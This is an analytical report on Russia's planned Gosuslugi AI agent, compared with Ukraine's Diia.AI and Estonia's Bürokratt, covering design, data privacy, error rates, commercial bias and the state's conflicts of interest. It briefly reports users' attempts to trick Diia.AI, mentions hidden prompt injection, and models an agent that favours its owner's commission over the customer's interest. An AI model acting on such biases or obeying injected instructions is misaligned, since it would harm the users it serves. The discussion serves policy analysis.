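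This would be a natural point for an agent to hand over to the user. It could prepare a contract for the sale of a car and send it to Goskey, where the owner would read and sign it. This protects the owner only if the agent can't trigger the signature itself, because otherwise the signature would no longer be evidence that a person had agreed to the document. Goskey is less suitable for small, frequent tasks, because few people would open a second app to confirm every dentist's appointment.

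Mishustin saw Goskey at an exhibition on 6 October 2026, but Zamakhina doesn't quote him on it. In his speech afterward, he said that large-scale use of AI would require changes in how the state works, so that federal, regional and municipal bodies could use AI without building their own capacity. This roughly describes a turnkey service, in which a central provider runs the model and agencies use it. Zamakhina doesn't report him using the word "turnkey", and mentions no provider, price or starting date.

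The state already has a shared platform called GosTech, on which agencies can build and run their information systems. Sber vice-president Alexey Kozyrev heads the department that manages the bank's GosTech program, according to CNews (2026). CNews also reported that Sber used a November conference to discuss the economic case for AI agents in government. GosTech could save each agency from building its own systems, but running a language model for tens of millions of people also requires a large number of specialized chips. Neither Mishustin nor Raduzhan gave a figure for how much of this computing capacity the state has.

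### The prototype

When Shadaev announced the prototype in June, Interfax's report didn't make clear whether he meant an assistant for state services only or for everyday life as well. RT's *Минцифры* (2026) paraphrases him as saying that the assistant should be able to interact with all the digital ecosystems to meet people's everyday needs, so he apparently meant the broader version.

Neither Interfax nor RT names the developer or the model, or says what the prototype can already do, who is testing it or when it will be ready. The later reports of Tsvetkov's and Shadaev's statements don't give these details either.

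Rostelecom, the state-controlled telecoms company that has long built and maintained the portal, is an obvious candidate for the developer, but this is a guess. The prototype may be a more capable version of Robot Max or a separate program. Tsvetkov said that work on assistants and agents would "continue", which suggests that the ministry had done some work on agents by September. However, the tasks he listed only concern dealings with the state, and nothing in the ministry's published plans shows that the prototype can order a taxi.

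Trial results will also depend on who the test users are. Belyi and Chugunov recommend testing AI services in limited pilots before mass use, with agreed measures of effectiveness and risk and with feedback from users. In their 2024 survey of 44 experts, about 91% thought Russians born from 1995 onward were ready to use personal AI assistants for things such as booking a doctor, but the experts did not consider older generations ready for digital change. Pensioners often deal with the state, so a trial with young volunteers in Moscow would make the prototype look better than it is. However, the survey recorded experts' opinions and did not test how older people managed with an actual assistant.

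### The choice of a Russian model

The national agent will almost certainly use a Russian model. The day before Shadaev spoke in November, Putin called for wider use of Russian AI agents and "sovereign" models, according to Коммерсантъ. In October, Mishustin had said the government would determine when critical infrastructure and sensitive areas may use only domestic foundation models, the large general models on which companies build AI products. Gosuslugi would very likely fall into one of those two categories.

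Which models qualify depends on what the government counts as domestic. Some Russian companies have made models by further training Chinese ones with freely available weights. A strict definition would exclude these and leave few candidates apart from Sber's and Yandex's own models. The ministry was testing models from both companies in 2024. Putin also proposed letting people choose between AI models in mobile and other operating systems. The ministry could offer a similar choice on Gosuslugi, which might ease worries about relying on a single company.

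The ministry's own 2024 comparison would be relevant evidence, but the officials who described Robot Max in autumn 2026 did not mention its results, and both companies have released new models since the comparison. Independent evidence on how well the current models handle state services seems to be lacking. General rankings are a poor substitute. MERA, one of the best-known sets of Russian-language tests, is not fully independent of the candidates because researchers at Sber helped create it. A high score on general knowledge and reasoning is also weak evidence of how often a model would choose the wrong benefit form.

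A better test would give each model several hundred realistic requests and dummy accounts to work with. Testers would record how many tasks it completed correctly, how many it got wrong without flagging the error, how often it asked for clarification when a request was ambiguous, and how much each completed task cost. The ministry could run this test without using anyone's real records, and publishing the results would answer many of the open questions about the prototype.

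### What an agent would still need

Computing capacity is the only shortage the ministry has openly admitted. Artemov reported that Raduzhan said in October the ministry lacked computing power and memory but had plans to deal with this. An agent would make the shortage worse because it has to call the model repeatedly while it plans, fetches information and checks the result. Gosuslugi had a monthly audience of 96 million in September 2026, according to a headline in Российская газета. If each of those people gave an agent one task a month, and each task took ten calls to the model, there would be 32 million calls a day, about 21 times the number of requests Robot Max was handling when the ministry planned its 2024 test. These assumptions are illustrative, but one task a month is not heavy use for an agent meant to meet everyday needs.

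Gosuslugi can already send applications to many state agencies and collect records from them, and an agent could reuse much of this. To use shops, taxis and private clinics, the agent would need each company to let outside software see prices and place and cancel orders. In RT's report, Shadaev expects the assistant to interact with all the ecosystems but doesn't explain why they would agree to it. Yandex, for example, might not want a state assistant to order its taxis, since it has its own assistant.

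An agent would also need a memory, unlike a chatbot, which can treat every conversation as new. A benefit application may take weeks, and the agency may ask a question halfway through, so the agent would have to keep a record of what it had filed, which documents it had used and what the user had told it. This is hard to reconcile with Shadaev's wish for a portal that stores no data. The ministry could keep the record on the user's phone, but it would then have to deal with lost phones and people who use several devices.

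ESIA already handles consents that let an organization see a person's data, but an agent would need permission to act in the person's name. A useful permission, such as "pay my traffic fines up to 5,000 rubles until the end of the year", would name the task, set a spending limit and expire. The user would need a simple way to cancel it, and the receiving agency would need a way to check that it was still valid.

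Even with permission, the agent should sometimes ask the user to confirm an action. Goskey could handle documents that need a signature, and a message in MAX might be enough for a small payment. Deciding which kind of confirmation each action needs is difficult. Asking every time would reduce the agent to a slow assistant, while asking too rarely would let mistakes through. Canceling a dentist's appointment is easy to undo, but withdrawing a benefit application after the deadline may not be, even though both take a single click.

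## How a national agent carries out a request: Ukraine's Diia.AI

Ukraine's digital ministry has already had to decide what a state agent may do alone and when it should stop and ask. Diia, the country's portal and app for state services, has about 24 million users. Diia.AI, a chat inside Diia, has issued documents to the public since September 2025, starting with the income certificate, an official statement of a person's earnings.

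### One request, step by step

The fullest technical account is Kitsoft's *Diia.AI* (2025), by the company that built the technology with the ministry. Mykhailo Fedorov's launch article, also called *Diia.AI*, adds some details from the minister of the time. Together they give roughly this path for someone who wants an income certificate:

1. The user logs in to Diia and consents to using the assistant, so the system has checked their identity before the conversation starts.
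2. The user types "I need an income certificate".
3. A filter blocks harmful or suspicious messages.
4. A second filter takes personal details out of the message.
5. Google's language model, Gemini, receives what is left and matches it to a service.
6. Diia's own software starts that service and fetches the user's records from the state registers.
7. The software generates the certificate from those records.
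8. Diia puts the certificate in the user's account and sends an email.

The order of the two filters is a guess, since neither article gives it.

Only the fifth step clearly needs a language model. Gemini works from a list of services written in the Model Context Protocol, a standard format for describing the tools a model can use. The list gives the information each service requires and the result to expect. Gemini's output amounts to "start the income certificate service", and ordinary software does the rest. Because Gemini never handles the income figure, it cannot invent one, and a more likely error is picking the wrong service.

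Neither article mentions the user confirming the order before Diia issues the certificate. The ministry's *A year of AI-driven transformation* (2026) describes the same direct process, in which the agent fills in the data and sends the document. This process seems reasonable for a certificate of the user's own income, because a mistaken one goes only to the user, who can ignore it.

The guidelines *Від ШІ-асистентів до ШІ-агентів* (2026), from Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation, recommend that an agent wait for a human click before it sends a letter or makes a financial transaction. Diia.AI handles traffic fines this way. According to the ministry, the agent notifies the driver of a fine in the chat and provides a payment link. The driver still makes the payment, so this function is closer to an assistant than the ministry's publicity suggests.

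The guidelines' summary table puts Diia.AI at level three on a scale of autonomy from zero to five, but a later chapter uses it as an example of a level-two assistant. Under the guidelines, an agent should plan its own steps, choose its tools and correct itself. Issuing an income certificate takes the same steps every time, so it needs no planning. Diia.AI is therefore good evidence that a state can connect a language model to its registers, but weak evidence about agents that have to work out their own steps.

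### What Google's model receives

Diia.AI runs partly on servers inside Diia's protected system and partly in Google's cloud. At launch it used Gemini 2.0 Flash on Vertex AI, Google's platform for running models, according to the ministry's *Uniting with Global Tech Leaders for AI Development* (2025). The registers and the software that reads them stay on the Ukrainian side. The ministry's *A global case study from Google* (2026) calls the barrier between the user and the model a "gateway".

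Accounts differ on how the gateway handles personal data. Kitsoft writes that the gateway removes it completely. Apolitical's *Diia.AI*, a case study written with AI assistance, says neutral placeholders replace the data and a government system later restores it. *People just sat there and attacked us*, a May 2026 report by the Ukrainian technology site dev.ua, says the acting minister, Oleksandr Bornyakov, described software that encodes the data, sends it to the model and decodes the reply.

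The difference would matter for a mother who writes, "I need a residency certificate for my son Andrii." If she had two sons and the gateway deleted the name, Diia would have to ask which one she meant. With a placeholder, Gemini would receive something like "my son, Person 1", and Diia could restore Andrii's name afterward. With encryption, the name would still travel to Google's cloud, but in unreadable form. The three accounts are probably loose descriptions of one mechanism, and placeholders fit them best.

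No filter of this kind is perfect. Tax numbers are easy to find because they have a fixed format, but Ukrainian names are harder because their endings change with grammatical case, and some sensitive messages contain no name. If a veteran writes that he lost a leg near Bakhmut and asks what he can claim, the gateway can't remove the sensitive details without removing information needed to answer him.

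Keeping personal data from the model also limits the advice it can give. Kitsoft says Gemini drafts a general response and Diia adds the personal data locally. This works well when a user wants to know their tax group, but the model can't work out whether they qualify for a subsidy without their income. Local software could do that calculation and send the model only the result, though each extra fact sent makes the user a little easier to identify.

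All these assurances come from the ministry, its contractor or Google, and none cites an outside audit. Google's *A Vision for AI in Government* (2025) says that the system hides citizens' data from the model, but this is Fedorov's answer in an interview, not independent confirmation. In *Ukrainian cyber resilience in focus* (2026), the ministry adds that the model does not store user data.

For general questions, such as how to sell a car, Fedorov compared the assistant to a well-read expert who answers from everything it has learned, and he acknowledged that the same question can get different answers. Two people who built the assistant, Denys Korovin in *AI as a Product* and Dmytro Ovcharenko in *Houston, We Have a Hallucination*, describe a more careful method called retrieval-augmented generation, in which software first finds relevant documents and gives them to the model with the question.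 Ovcharenko, the ministry's technical head for AI, presents this as a defense against misinformation. It is the better design for benefit rules because they change after a model's training ends.

### From one certificate to about seven functions

The portal version opened in September 2025 as a public test. It could issue the income certificate and explain how to use Diia's other services. By December, Kitsoft reported that users could also look up their business status, tax group, property, and pension and insurance records.

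The mobile version of May 2026 added residency certificates for adults and children, and the fines. The portal began accepting spoken requests in July. The ministry's *Just say your request* (2026) lists what people can ask for aloud, and the income certificate is still the only document on the list.

The app has gone somewhat further. In July, Valeria Koval wrote in her column *Дия становится ближе* (2026), for the Ukrainian channel 24 Kanal, that users could also get a child's birth certificate, share a car's registration document and donate to the armed forces. She described people doing this by voice, but that was probably premature, because EconoTimes' *Ukraine's Diia AI Agent Reached 3 Million Citizens in Its First Month* (2026) cites an October update in which the ministry still expected voice in the app by the end of the year.

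The ministry had hoped to move faster. In *Our goal is to launch AI in the Diia app* (2025), Ovcharenko said that 20 services accounted for 70% of all requests in Diia, and that the team would start with the ten most popular. By July 2026, reports described about seven actions, including the payment link, and some, such as the donation, are not really core state services. Gemini could already discuss 200 services in October 2025, so language is probably not the bottleneck. Connecting each service to its register seems to take much longer.

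Next, the ministry wants Diia to offer services before people ask for them. InternetUA's *"Дія" почне сама пропонувати потрібні державні послуги для громадян* (2026) reported in August that the app would use register data, such as whether someone is a student, to suggest programs and payments. Oksana Ferchuk, who by then headed the ministry, planned the first such service for the end of 2026. The team was still deciding how to display the suggestions without annoying people.

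### Use, completion and errors

Nearly all the figures on Diia.AI come from the ministry, which has an interest in its success. They show that many people have tried the assistant but, at least on the portal, few have completed a service with it. By March 2026, more than 200,000 people had used it and it had issued over 6,000 certificates, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine eyes AI agents that offer government services to citizens automatically* (2026). That is about three certificates for every 100 users. The ratio was almost the same in the early weeks, when dev.ua's *Over 35,000 Ukrainians have already used "Diia.AI"* reported just over 1,000 certificates.

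Many of Diia.AI's first users were probably just trying it out. *Let's make Ukraine an AI-friendly state*, published by dev.ua, reported 20,000 messages on the first day. The ministry's account of the Google case study gives 64,000 for the first two weeks, so nearly a third of them came on day one. According to the same account, people ordered a quarter of that day's income certificates through the chat, though that share may not have lasted.

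The figures for May 2026 conflict. In dev.ua's report, Bornyakov said that the portal assistant had issued more than 350,000 certificates and received over 6 million requests. Glavnoe's *Ukraine launches Diia.AI, the world's first national AI agent for public services* (2026) instead reports him as saying that it had 350,000 users and 2 million messages. Glavnoe's version is much more plausible because it matches the June ministry update that EconoTimes cites, whereas dev.ua's would require the number of certificates to have grown nearly sixtyfold in about two months.

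Bornyakov said that a very large share of the requests were attempts to trick the bot, and that the team had to add extra protection. People typed these attacks openly into the chat, which makes them easier to guard against than hostile instructions hidden in a document that an agent reads.

The app reached far more people. *Million in a Week* (razomua.media, 2026) reported a million users within about a week, and EconoTimes, again citing the ministry, reported 3 million in the first month, or about one in eight Diia users. Neither report gives the number of documents these users received.

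The ministry has not released the share of certificate requests that ended with the right certificate, which would be the most useful figure. Apolitical reports user satisfaction above 80% in the early rollout. The ministry's better-known figure of more than 90% is easy to mistake for a Diia.AI result because RBC-Ukraine printed it in the same article as the Diia.AI figures, but it belongs to a separate AI consultant that answers support questions in about five seconds. It measures how many inquiries needed no human operator, and an inquiry can end without one because the user gave up. As razomua.media pointed out, the ministry publishes neither an error rate nor a procedure for appealing against the agent's decisions.

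Evidence from elsewhere is only loosely comparable. The Ukrainian guidelines cite George.AI, a chatbot at the labor department of the US state of Georgia, which has handled over 2.5 million inquiries since 2022 with a claimed accuracy of about 97%. At that rate, about 75,000 answers would have been wrong. George.AI also has an easier task than Diia.AI, because it answers questions rather than completing services.

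Tests of commercial customer service come closer to an agent's work. In June 2025 the company Sierra published τ²-bench, in which agents solve simulated customers' problems by looking up and changing records. The best model at the time completed about half of the telecom tasks. Two months later OpenAI reported that GPT-5 completed 97%. Newer models are stronger still, so the language model may no longer be the main obstacle. But the simulated phone company has clean records and clear rules, which real state registers often lack.

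### The claim to be first

The evidence for the ministry's claim that Diia.AI is the world's first national AI agent is weaker than it appears. Digital State UA's *Diia.AI*, which reprints Kitsoft's text, cites a certificate from the World Record Book, registered in Kyiv at a summit named after the Ukrainian government's own innovation strategy. The OECD's database entry *Diia.AI* (2026) repeats the claim, but Ukraine's national contact point submitted the entry, and it closely follows Fedorov's article. According to Digital State UA's *Diia.AI Named Europe's Top GovTech Solution for Citizens*, the European Commission's award was for practical impact, focus on citizens and fast rollout, so it doesn't show that Diia.AI was first.

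Albania also has a claim to the first national AI agent. Its virtual assistant, Diella, launched on the state portal e-Albania in January 2025, about eight months before Diia.AI. By that September, when the prime minister gave Diella the title of minister, Albanian officials credited it with helping to issue more than 36,000 documents. Whether Diella counts as the first agent depends on how much of the ordering it did for users.

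Ukraine was among the first countries to complete a government service inside a chat with a modern language model, and may have been the first. It no longer has the longest list of services available by chat, at least on paper, since Kazakhstan has 50 and Diia.AI has about seven.

### What a 1% error rate would mean

Mistakes compound over a series of steps. If each step of an eight-step request like the income certificate independently worked 99% of the time, the whole request would succeed only about 92% of the time. These figures are illustrative.

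Even if the agent got only 1% of whole requests wrong, 1.2 million requests would go wrong each month if each of Gosuslugi's 120 million users made one a month. If the agent were instead 99% reliable at each step of a request, about 9 million would go wrong.

Automatic checks can greatly reduce these errors. If software caught and corrected nine out of ten mistakes at every step, each step would work 99.9% of the time and the whole request about 99.2% of the time. The 9 million errors would fall to just under 1 million. Some checks are simple, such as comparing the name on a finished certificate with the name on the account.

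A confirmation screen catches some other mistakes. A father requesting his daughter's residency certificate will notice if the screen offers his son's, but he is much less likely to spot a wrong apartment number in an address he has seen many times. The guidelines warn of this kind of "rubber-stamping", so it would be unwise to rely on confirmation to catch most errors.

The assumption of independence is also too simple. When a register goes down, thousands of requests fail together. A model that misreads a regional expression will probably misread it again for the next person who uses it. An agent could therefore have a good average success rate while failing one group of people most of the time. Errors the agent reports as successes are more worrying than visible failures. A user who gets no certificate will try again, but one whose application went to the wrong program may find out only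 after the deadline.

An estimate of one request per user per month may well be too high. In October 2025, Ovcharenko expected the Ukrainian portal assistant to reach 300,000 requests a month, twice the original forecast, on a portal with 6 million users a year. That is one request a month for every 20 users. At the same rate, 120 million people would make 6 million requests a month, and a 1% error rate would produce 60,000 errors. Demand would probably be higher in an app, as it was in Ukraine.

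### Estonia's Bürokratt

Estonia has taken a slower route with Bürokratt, which is meant to become a network of assistants belonging to different agencies. Each assistant answers only from its own agency's data. In September 2025, the month Diia.AI opened to the public, Liutkevičius (2025) reported in *Läbipaistvad ja privaatsed TI-assistendid riigisüsteemides* that the version with a language model was live on one agency's website and that more than ten other agencies were testing it.

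Liutkevičius, the Estonian official in charge of the work, laid out four stages. The first is a chatbot for a single agency. The second is an assistant that covers a whole field and can search in several steps. In the third, an agency's assistant can provide services that involve no sensitive data. The fourth is a personal assistant, which Liutkevičius said would explain procedures, help fill in forms and remind people of deadlines. Diia.AI already does more than that with an income certificate.

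In a more adventurous example from the presentation, neighbors put their garage sales on a shared map for one weekend. The system checks their identities, confirms their addresses and publishes the map, then takes it down and deletes the data when the weekend is over. No ordinary portal offers an agent that could set up small temporary services like this, but in 2025 it was still only an idea.

In the Estonian design, the tax office handles questions about tax rules and the road authority handles questions about driving licenses, so each answer comes from the people who know the subject. A mistake in one agency's texts also affects only that agency's answers. But a family with a new baby needs several agencies at once, and somebody has to get their assistants to work together. Diia avoids much of that trouble because its services already share one platform.

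Gosuslugi has a single portal, like Diia, but separate agencies behind it, as in Estonia. The ministry's plan to put Robot Max on 1,200 government websites would make Gosuslugi look a little like Bürokratt from the outside, though with one central bot instead of many local ones.

### What carries over to Russia

Diia.AI's basic mechanism should transfer fairly well to Russia. Russia already has a state login, ESIA, and a system for requesting records, SMEV, so a Russian agent could also use the language model to recognize the request and leave the rest to ordinary software. Starting with certificates would make sense there too, because they depend on official records and mistakes are usually easy to fix.

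Kitsoft credits Diia.AI's quick launch to Liquio, the platform on which Diia's portal services already ran in a standard format. Gosuslugi would need a similar machine-readable description of every service the agent would use, and the agreement of the agency behind each one. This is manageable for 50 services, but it would be slow if each register needs separate work, as Ukraine's experience suggests.

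Google's cloud is not a realistic option for the Russian state, and Ukraine is uneasy about relying on it too. Apolitical lists cost, capacity and sovereignty among the long-term concerns about a model run outside government, and EconoTimes reports that the Ukrainian ministry is developing a national model, Siaivo, with the telecom company Kyivstar. A Russian model on state servers would keep the data in the country, but Russia's digital development ministry has admitted that it is short of computing power. If the ministry rented capacity from Sber or Yandex, it would still need a gateway like Diia's to keep citizens' data out of the company's commercial ecosystem.

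Gosuslugi also differs in scale, with about five times as many users as Diia. If one in eight of them tried an agent in its first month, as in Ukraine, that would be 15 million people. Moving from the Ukrainian portal to the app meant going from 6 million users a year to 22 million. Ovcharenko said the greatest challenge in that move was scaling the architecture, connecting the registers, managing the load and ensuring security.

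Diia.AI offers almost no evidence for the larger version of Shadaev's idea, the "one button" for everyday needs. Apart from payments and donations, it works only within a single state platform. It doesn't compare prices, order groceries or negotiate with a taxi company's software, and no company has had to decide whether to give it access to its services.

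## Whether a state agent would be neutral

Shadaev also argues that a company's agent will favor the company's own ecosystem, while Gosuslugi is equally distant from all ecosystems. He has good reason to distrust companies' agents, but his claim about Gosuslugi is weaker, because the state owns just over half of Sber and is the other party in many of the matters people would hand to the agent.

### The commercial agents

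Yandex launched Alice as a voice assistant in 2017, and by June 2026 Shadaev was calling it the leading AI assistant in Russia. Yandex also runs a search engine, a taxi service, food delivery and an online marketplace, so Alice has many in-house services to recommend. In August, Ведомости's *«Алиса AI» начнет продавать товары селлеров без собственных сайтов* (2026) reported that Alice would start selling goods for merchants without websites and let buyers order in the chat, which would mean that Alice both recommends products and sells them.

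Alice's influence on shopping probably extends well beyond the chat. Samusenko's *Решают алгоритмы* (2026) reports that for every purchase of a recommended product within an AI chat, people make about four purchases of the same product on shop sites and marketplaces. Some of those buyers would presumably have chosen the product anyway. Still, a rule that covered only sales completed in the chat could miss most of the purchases that a recommendation affects. Samusenko also cites Yandex's own data, which show that in about a third of queries about choosing a product, people move from search to an AI chat and then to a shop.

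Sber's first deputy chairman, Alexander Vedyakhin, promotes the agents that the bank sells to businesses. In September he described AI as a manager's daily assistant in an interview, Kurnakova's *«ГигаАгент» Сбера и бум ИИ* (2026). In November he predicted that agents could soon be ordinary parties to deals, especially between companies (Ведомости's *Александр Ведяхин* (2026)).

Vedyakhin told Коммерсантъ that Sber's own analysts estimate agents could save between 12 trillion and just over 40 trillion rubles in payroll costs. He said this did not mean workers would lose their jobs, since they could change what they do or create more value. Even the low estimate is more than the 11.2 trillion rubles expected from AI as a whole in the national AI strategy, though the two figures may measure different things. The range is too wide to be a very useful forecast, but it shows how large a market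 Sber believes it is competing for.

In the same interview, Vedyakhin discussed who gets the customer when an agent chooses the goods. Sber's chief executive, German Gref, said that agents would weaken marketplaces' influence over buyers, and that platforms would have to give up commissions and compete on the quality of their services, according to Sergeeva's *Герман Греф выделил пять трендов платформенной экономики* (2026). This forecast is convenient for Sber, whose own marketplace has long been much smaller than the market leaders, Wildberries and Ozon.

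Andrey Dyadyunov, who leads generative AI development at Ozon, sounded less worried. He told Samusenko that how a buyer chose a product makes no difference to traffic. That is true as long as the buyer still ends up on Ozon, but an agent that compares several shops can send the buyer elsewhere and hide the advertising that a marketplace sells around its search results. The commentator Anastasia Pukhalskaya, in *Маркетплейсы могут потерять главное* (2026), describes this as new competition between trading platforms and the developers of agents.

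Shadaev's suspicion of the ecosystems has a precedent. In 2021 Russia's antimonopoly service opened a case against Yandex for displaying its own services more prominently than competitors' in search results. Yandex settled in early 2022, agreeing to pay 1.5 billion rubles and change how it displayed rival services. Users of a search page can still scroll down to the competing links, but an agent that returns with one completed purchase shows them much less.

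### How a commission can change the choice

Suppose a driver asks an agent to buy car insurance, and two policies offer the same cover. Policy A costs 6,000 rubles and pays the agent nothing. Policy B costs 6,500 rubles and pays the agent's owner a commission of 800. The agent gives each policy a score and buys the one with the higher score:

score = −price + *w* × commission

The weight *w* is how many of the customer's rubles the agent will give up to earn one ruble for its owner. If *w* is zero, the agent considers only the price.

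| Weight on commission | Score of A | Score of B | Agent buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6,000 | −6,500 | A |
| 0.5 | −6,000 | −6,100 | A |
| 0.625 | −6,000 | −6,000 | Either |
| 1 | −6,000 | −5,700 | B |

The agent switches to the worse policy once *w* exceeds 0.625, the point where 800 × *w* equals the price difference of 500 rubles. An agent that valued its owner's money as much as the customer's (*w* = 1) would therefore buy the worse policy. If a million drivers used it, they would overpay by 500 million rubles, and the owner would collect 800 million.

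In this made-up example, the agent's choice depends on the difference between the commissions. If A paid 300 rubles and B paid 800, the agent would switch only at a weight of 1. If both paid the same, it would always choose the cheaper policy. A flat fee per purchase would therefore remove the reason to prefer one seller over another, although the agent would still earn more by persuading the driver to buy than by advising him to wait.

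A driver would struggle to detect the weight from a single purchase, because B might also have had faster claims handling or better reviews, and the agent could honestly mention either. The company's engineers might not know the weight either. If they train a model to increase revenue per conversation, it can learn to favor products with high commissions even if nobody wrote that rule.

Shadaev proposes removing the commission. A state agent that earned nothing from sellers would buy policy A here, which is a real advantage. But it could still be biased in other ways. If the ministry told it to treat policies from state-owned insurers as 600 rubles cheaper than they are, and B came from such an insurer, B would score −5,900 and win, at the same cost to the driver as before.

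### Rules for sellers and tests for the agent

Sellers have asked for protection from biased agents. On 3 December 2026 Коммерсантъ reported that APET, an association of online merchants, had written to Prime Minister Mishustin asking that sellers have equal access to buyers and that companies disclose any commercial interest behind an agent's recommendations. The government's staff replied that they would consider the letter in the usual way. According to Business FM's *Селлеры просят разработать правила для торговли через ИИ-агентов* (2026), sellers fear that only large brands will reach buyers through agents, and that even they will have to pay a lot.

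APET's request covered agents in general, but a Gosuslugi agent that shopped for people would need the same rules. Equal access would mean that any lawful seller could submit offers in a common format, with the price, delivery cost, delivery time and return terms, and that nobody could pay for a better position. Small merchants would also need a cheap way to connect, because if joining required a team of programmers, big brands would have an advantage even without paid placement.

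The ministry would have to publish what the agent ranks by and how much each factor counts. A law in force since October 2023 already requires Russian websites that use recommendation algorithms to publish rules about them, but the typical notice describes the kinds of data a site collects and doesn't help users work out why one product ranked above another. Sellers will adapt to exact weights if they are published. If the agent ranked by list price, for example, some merchants would cut the price and raise the delivery charge, so it would have to rank by price plus delivery.

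Outside auditors could then check whether the agent follows its published rules. They could use test accounts to submit the same request many times, changing one thing at a time, such as the commission or the seller's owner or brand size. If policy B moved up when only its commission rose, the auditors would have found the bias without reading any code. They would have to repeat the test after every update, since a new version of the model can rank products differently under the same written rules.

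A regulator could also impose disclosure, a ban on paid placement and paired tests on Yandex and Sber, so these arrangements do not require the state to run the agent. Pukhalskaya favors rules of this kind, arguing that agents should get access to trading platforms on transparent and uniform terms. In November, the economy ministry proposed rules for purchases through AI agents, according to Sostav's *Минэк предложил установить правила покупок через ИИ-агентов* (2026).

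### The state's ties to the ecosystems

Sber paid record dividends of about 787 billion rubles on its 2024 profits, and roughly half went to the state, its majority shareholder. If a Gosuslugi agent directed people to Sber's loans instead of a private bank's, the budget would benefit, even if neither Gosuslugi nor the ministry received a commission. There is no evidence that anyone plans this, and the finance officials who care about Sber's dividends do not run the portal. But the agent is supposed to be neutral between companies, and its owner would have a large stake in one of them.

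The portal is also tied to VK, the company behind Russia's largest social network, through the messenger MAX, which VK developed. VK is an ecosystem too, with advertising, games and music. If MAX became the main place to talk to the national agent, VK would get the daily visits that all companies with ecosystems want. Yandex might reasonably ask for its assistant Alice to have the same connection to Gosuslugi.

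"Equidistant" therefore doesn't describe the present very well, though it could be a rule for the future. The ministry could make it true by giving the same portal access to every messenger and assistant that met a published security standard. It would also need to stop the agent from preferring state-owned firms. Neither commitment appears in the reports of Shadaev's speech.

Companies would have to cooperate too, and some already see an advantage in giving outside agents access. In November Vedomosti reported that Tochka Bank, which serves small businesses, had opened its services to AI agents. A smaller company like Tochka can gain customers this way, but an ecosystem with its own popular assistant has more to lose.

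### Disputes with the state

The state is probably a more neutral adviser on groceries than a supermarket chain, but it has a conflict of interest when it advises someone on a traffic fine, because it is the party demanding the money. It also sets the rules for benefits and decides who gets them, assesses taxes and calls men up for military service. This conflict would therefore arise constantly for an agent with access to all the state's services.

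A driver might receive a 3,000-ruble fine that he thinks is wrong. Russian law gives a 25% discount on many traffic fines paid within 30 days, so he could pay 2,250 rubles. Drivers can also use Gosuslugi to appeal against fines from traffic cameras. If the appeal took too long for him to keep the discount, and he had to pay the full 3,000 rubles if he lost, his expected cost would be 3,000 × (1 − *p*), where *p* is his probability of winning. Appealing would then have a lower expected cost than paying early if *p* were above 25%.

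An agent working for the driver would therefore estimate his chances and recommend an appeal if they were far enough above one in four to justify his time. An agent working for the treasury would show him the discount and a payment button. The second agent wouldn't have to lie, and it could even look more helpful, since most people like to be done with a fine quickly and the ministry might record the payment as a completed service.

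A refused benefit raises the same problem with more at stake. If the Social Fund turns down a family's application because of a car the father has sold, the agent could explain the decision, or it could find the sale contract and draft a complaint. The Fund might not welcome a state agent that drafted a well-argued complaint for every doubtful refusal. The officials developing the agent work for the same government and would probably hear from the Fund about the extra work.

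The conflict is greatest over military service. Under a law of April 2023, draft offices can send a summons to a man's Gosuslugi account as well as on paper, and they enter it in an online register. The summons counts as served seven days after it appears in the register, whether or not he has opened it, so he can't avoid being served by deleting his account. In autumn 2025 the General Staff said that electronic summonses would go out in Moscow, Mari El, Ryazan and Sakhalin. Since January 2026, draft offices have been able to call men in for medical examinations and draft board hearings all year round.

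The law enforces the summons through other state services. A summoned man can lose the right to leave the country. If he fails to appear within 20 days of the date set for his appearance, he can also lose the right to drive, register a car or a home, or take out a loan. If he then asked the agent to register his car, it would have to enforce the penalty by refusing.

A student might ask the agent to withdraw him from university. An agent designed to serve the student would first warn him that leaving could end his draft deferment, rather than file the form without a warning and let the university's records reach the draft office. The student might also want to know what happens to people who ignore a summons, but hesitate to ask through a program linked to his name and passport number. Officials have not said whether the agent would store such questions or which agencies could read them.

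Russians already associate Gosuslugi with the draft. Searches for how to delete a Gosuslugi account jumped in Russia when parliament passed the conscription law in April 2023. A promise that the agent has no commercial interest does not address the draft, which is what concerns the men most affected.

The ministry could reduce these conflicts but not eliminate them. Whenever the agent reported a fine or a refusal, it could mention the right to appeal and the deadline. The ministry could publish how often the agent suggested an appeal and how those appeals ended. For cases that need an argument, the agent could pass the file, with the user's consent, to a lawyer or an independent organization. A similar service in the United States, the Taxpayer Advocate Service, is part of the tax agency, the IRS, and helps people in disputes with it. It works partly because its head reports directly to Congress,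 and a Russian equivalent would need similar protection from the agencies it challenged.

### The case for a public agent and the case against it

Shadaev sees the state as an intermediary between competing ecosystems. The American security expert Bruce Schneier made a more general case in his 2023 essay *AI and Trust*. He warned that companies' assistants would act like friends while working for the companies, and he called for public AI models as an alternative. A state agency has a legal duty to serve everyone who qualifies and doesn't need to profit from each of them. Claiming a small disability allowance for a villager earns no commission, so a company has little reason to make its agent good at it.

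Universal access is a stronger argument for a state agent that handles dealings with the government than for one that does shopping. Most adults already have confirmed Gosuslugi accounts and can use the portal for free, whereas a company could charge for its best agent or restrict it to customers of its bank. But supermarkets and taxi firms already want nearly everyone as a customer, so it's less clear what gap a public shopping agent would fill.

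Schneier also argued that a public model needs political accountability. This is hard to achieve in Russia, where the courts rarely rule against the government on sensitive matters and the authorities have closed or driven abroad many of the organizations that would investigate a biased state agent. Russians who dislike how a state agent works have fewer ways to force a correction than Americans, who can complain to a newspaper or vote for the opposition. Neutrality would therefore depend more on technical safeguards such as published logs and outside tests, which the government could also withdraw.

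The United States has debated this kind of service. In 2024 the IRS let people in 12 states file their tax returns with a free tool called Direct File. Senator Elizabeth Warren backed it to spare people the fees of commercial software. Intuit, which makes the best-selling tax program, and the anti-tax campaigner Grover Norquist objected that an agency that collects and audits taxes shouldn't also prepare the returns. Intuit stood to lose customers, but its objection was fair, because a tax collector has less reason than a private company to build software that looks for every deduction.

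The Direct File pilot handled about 140,000 returns, and 90% of surveyed users rated it excellent or above average. The government dropped Direct File after the 2025 season. The rating shows that users liked the tool, but not whether they paid the right amount of tax. To test neutrality, researchers would have had to enter the same households' data into Direct File and several commercial programs and compare the tax due. A similar comparison for Gosuslugi, using test families and known benefit rules, would be much better evidence than Shadaev's assurance or a company's objection.

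If Gref's forecast is right and agents make platforms compete on quality and give up commissions, the market will remove some of the bias without a public agent. Sellers might object that this would not be enough, because the agent's owner could charge them the commission that marketplaces charge now.

 The sellers who wrote to Mishustin fear much the same thing.

### The model supplier and Putin's proposal

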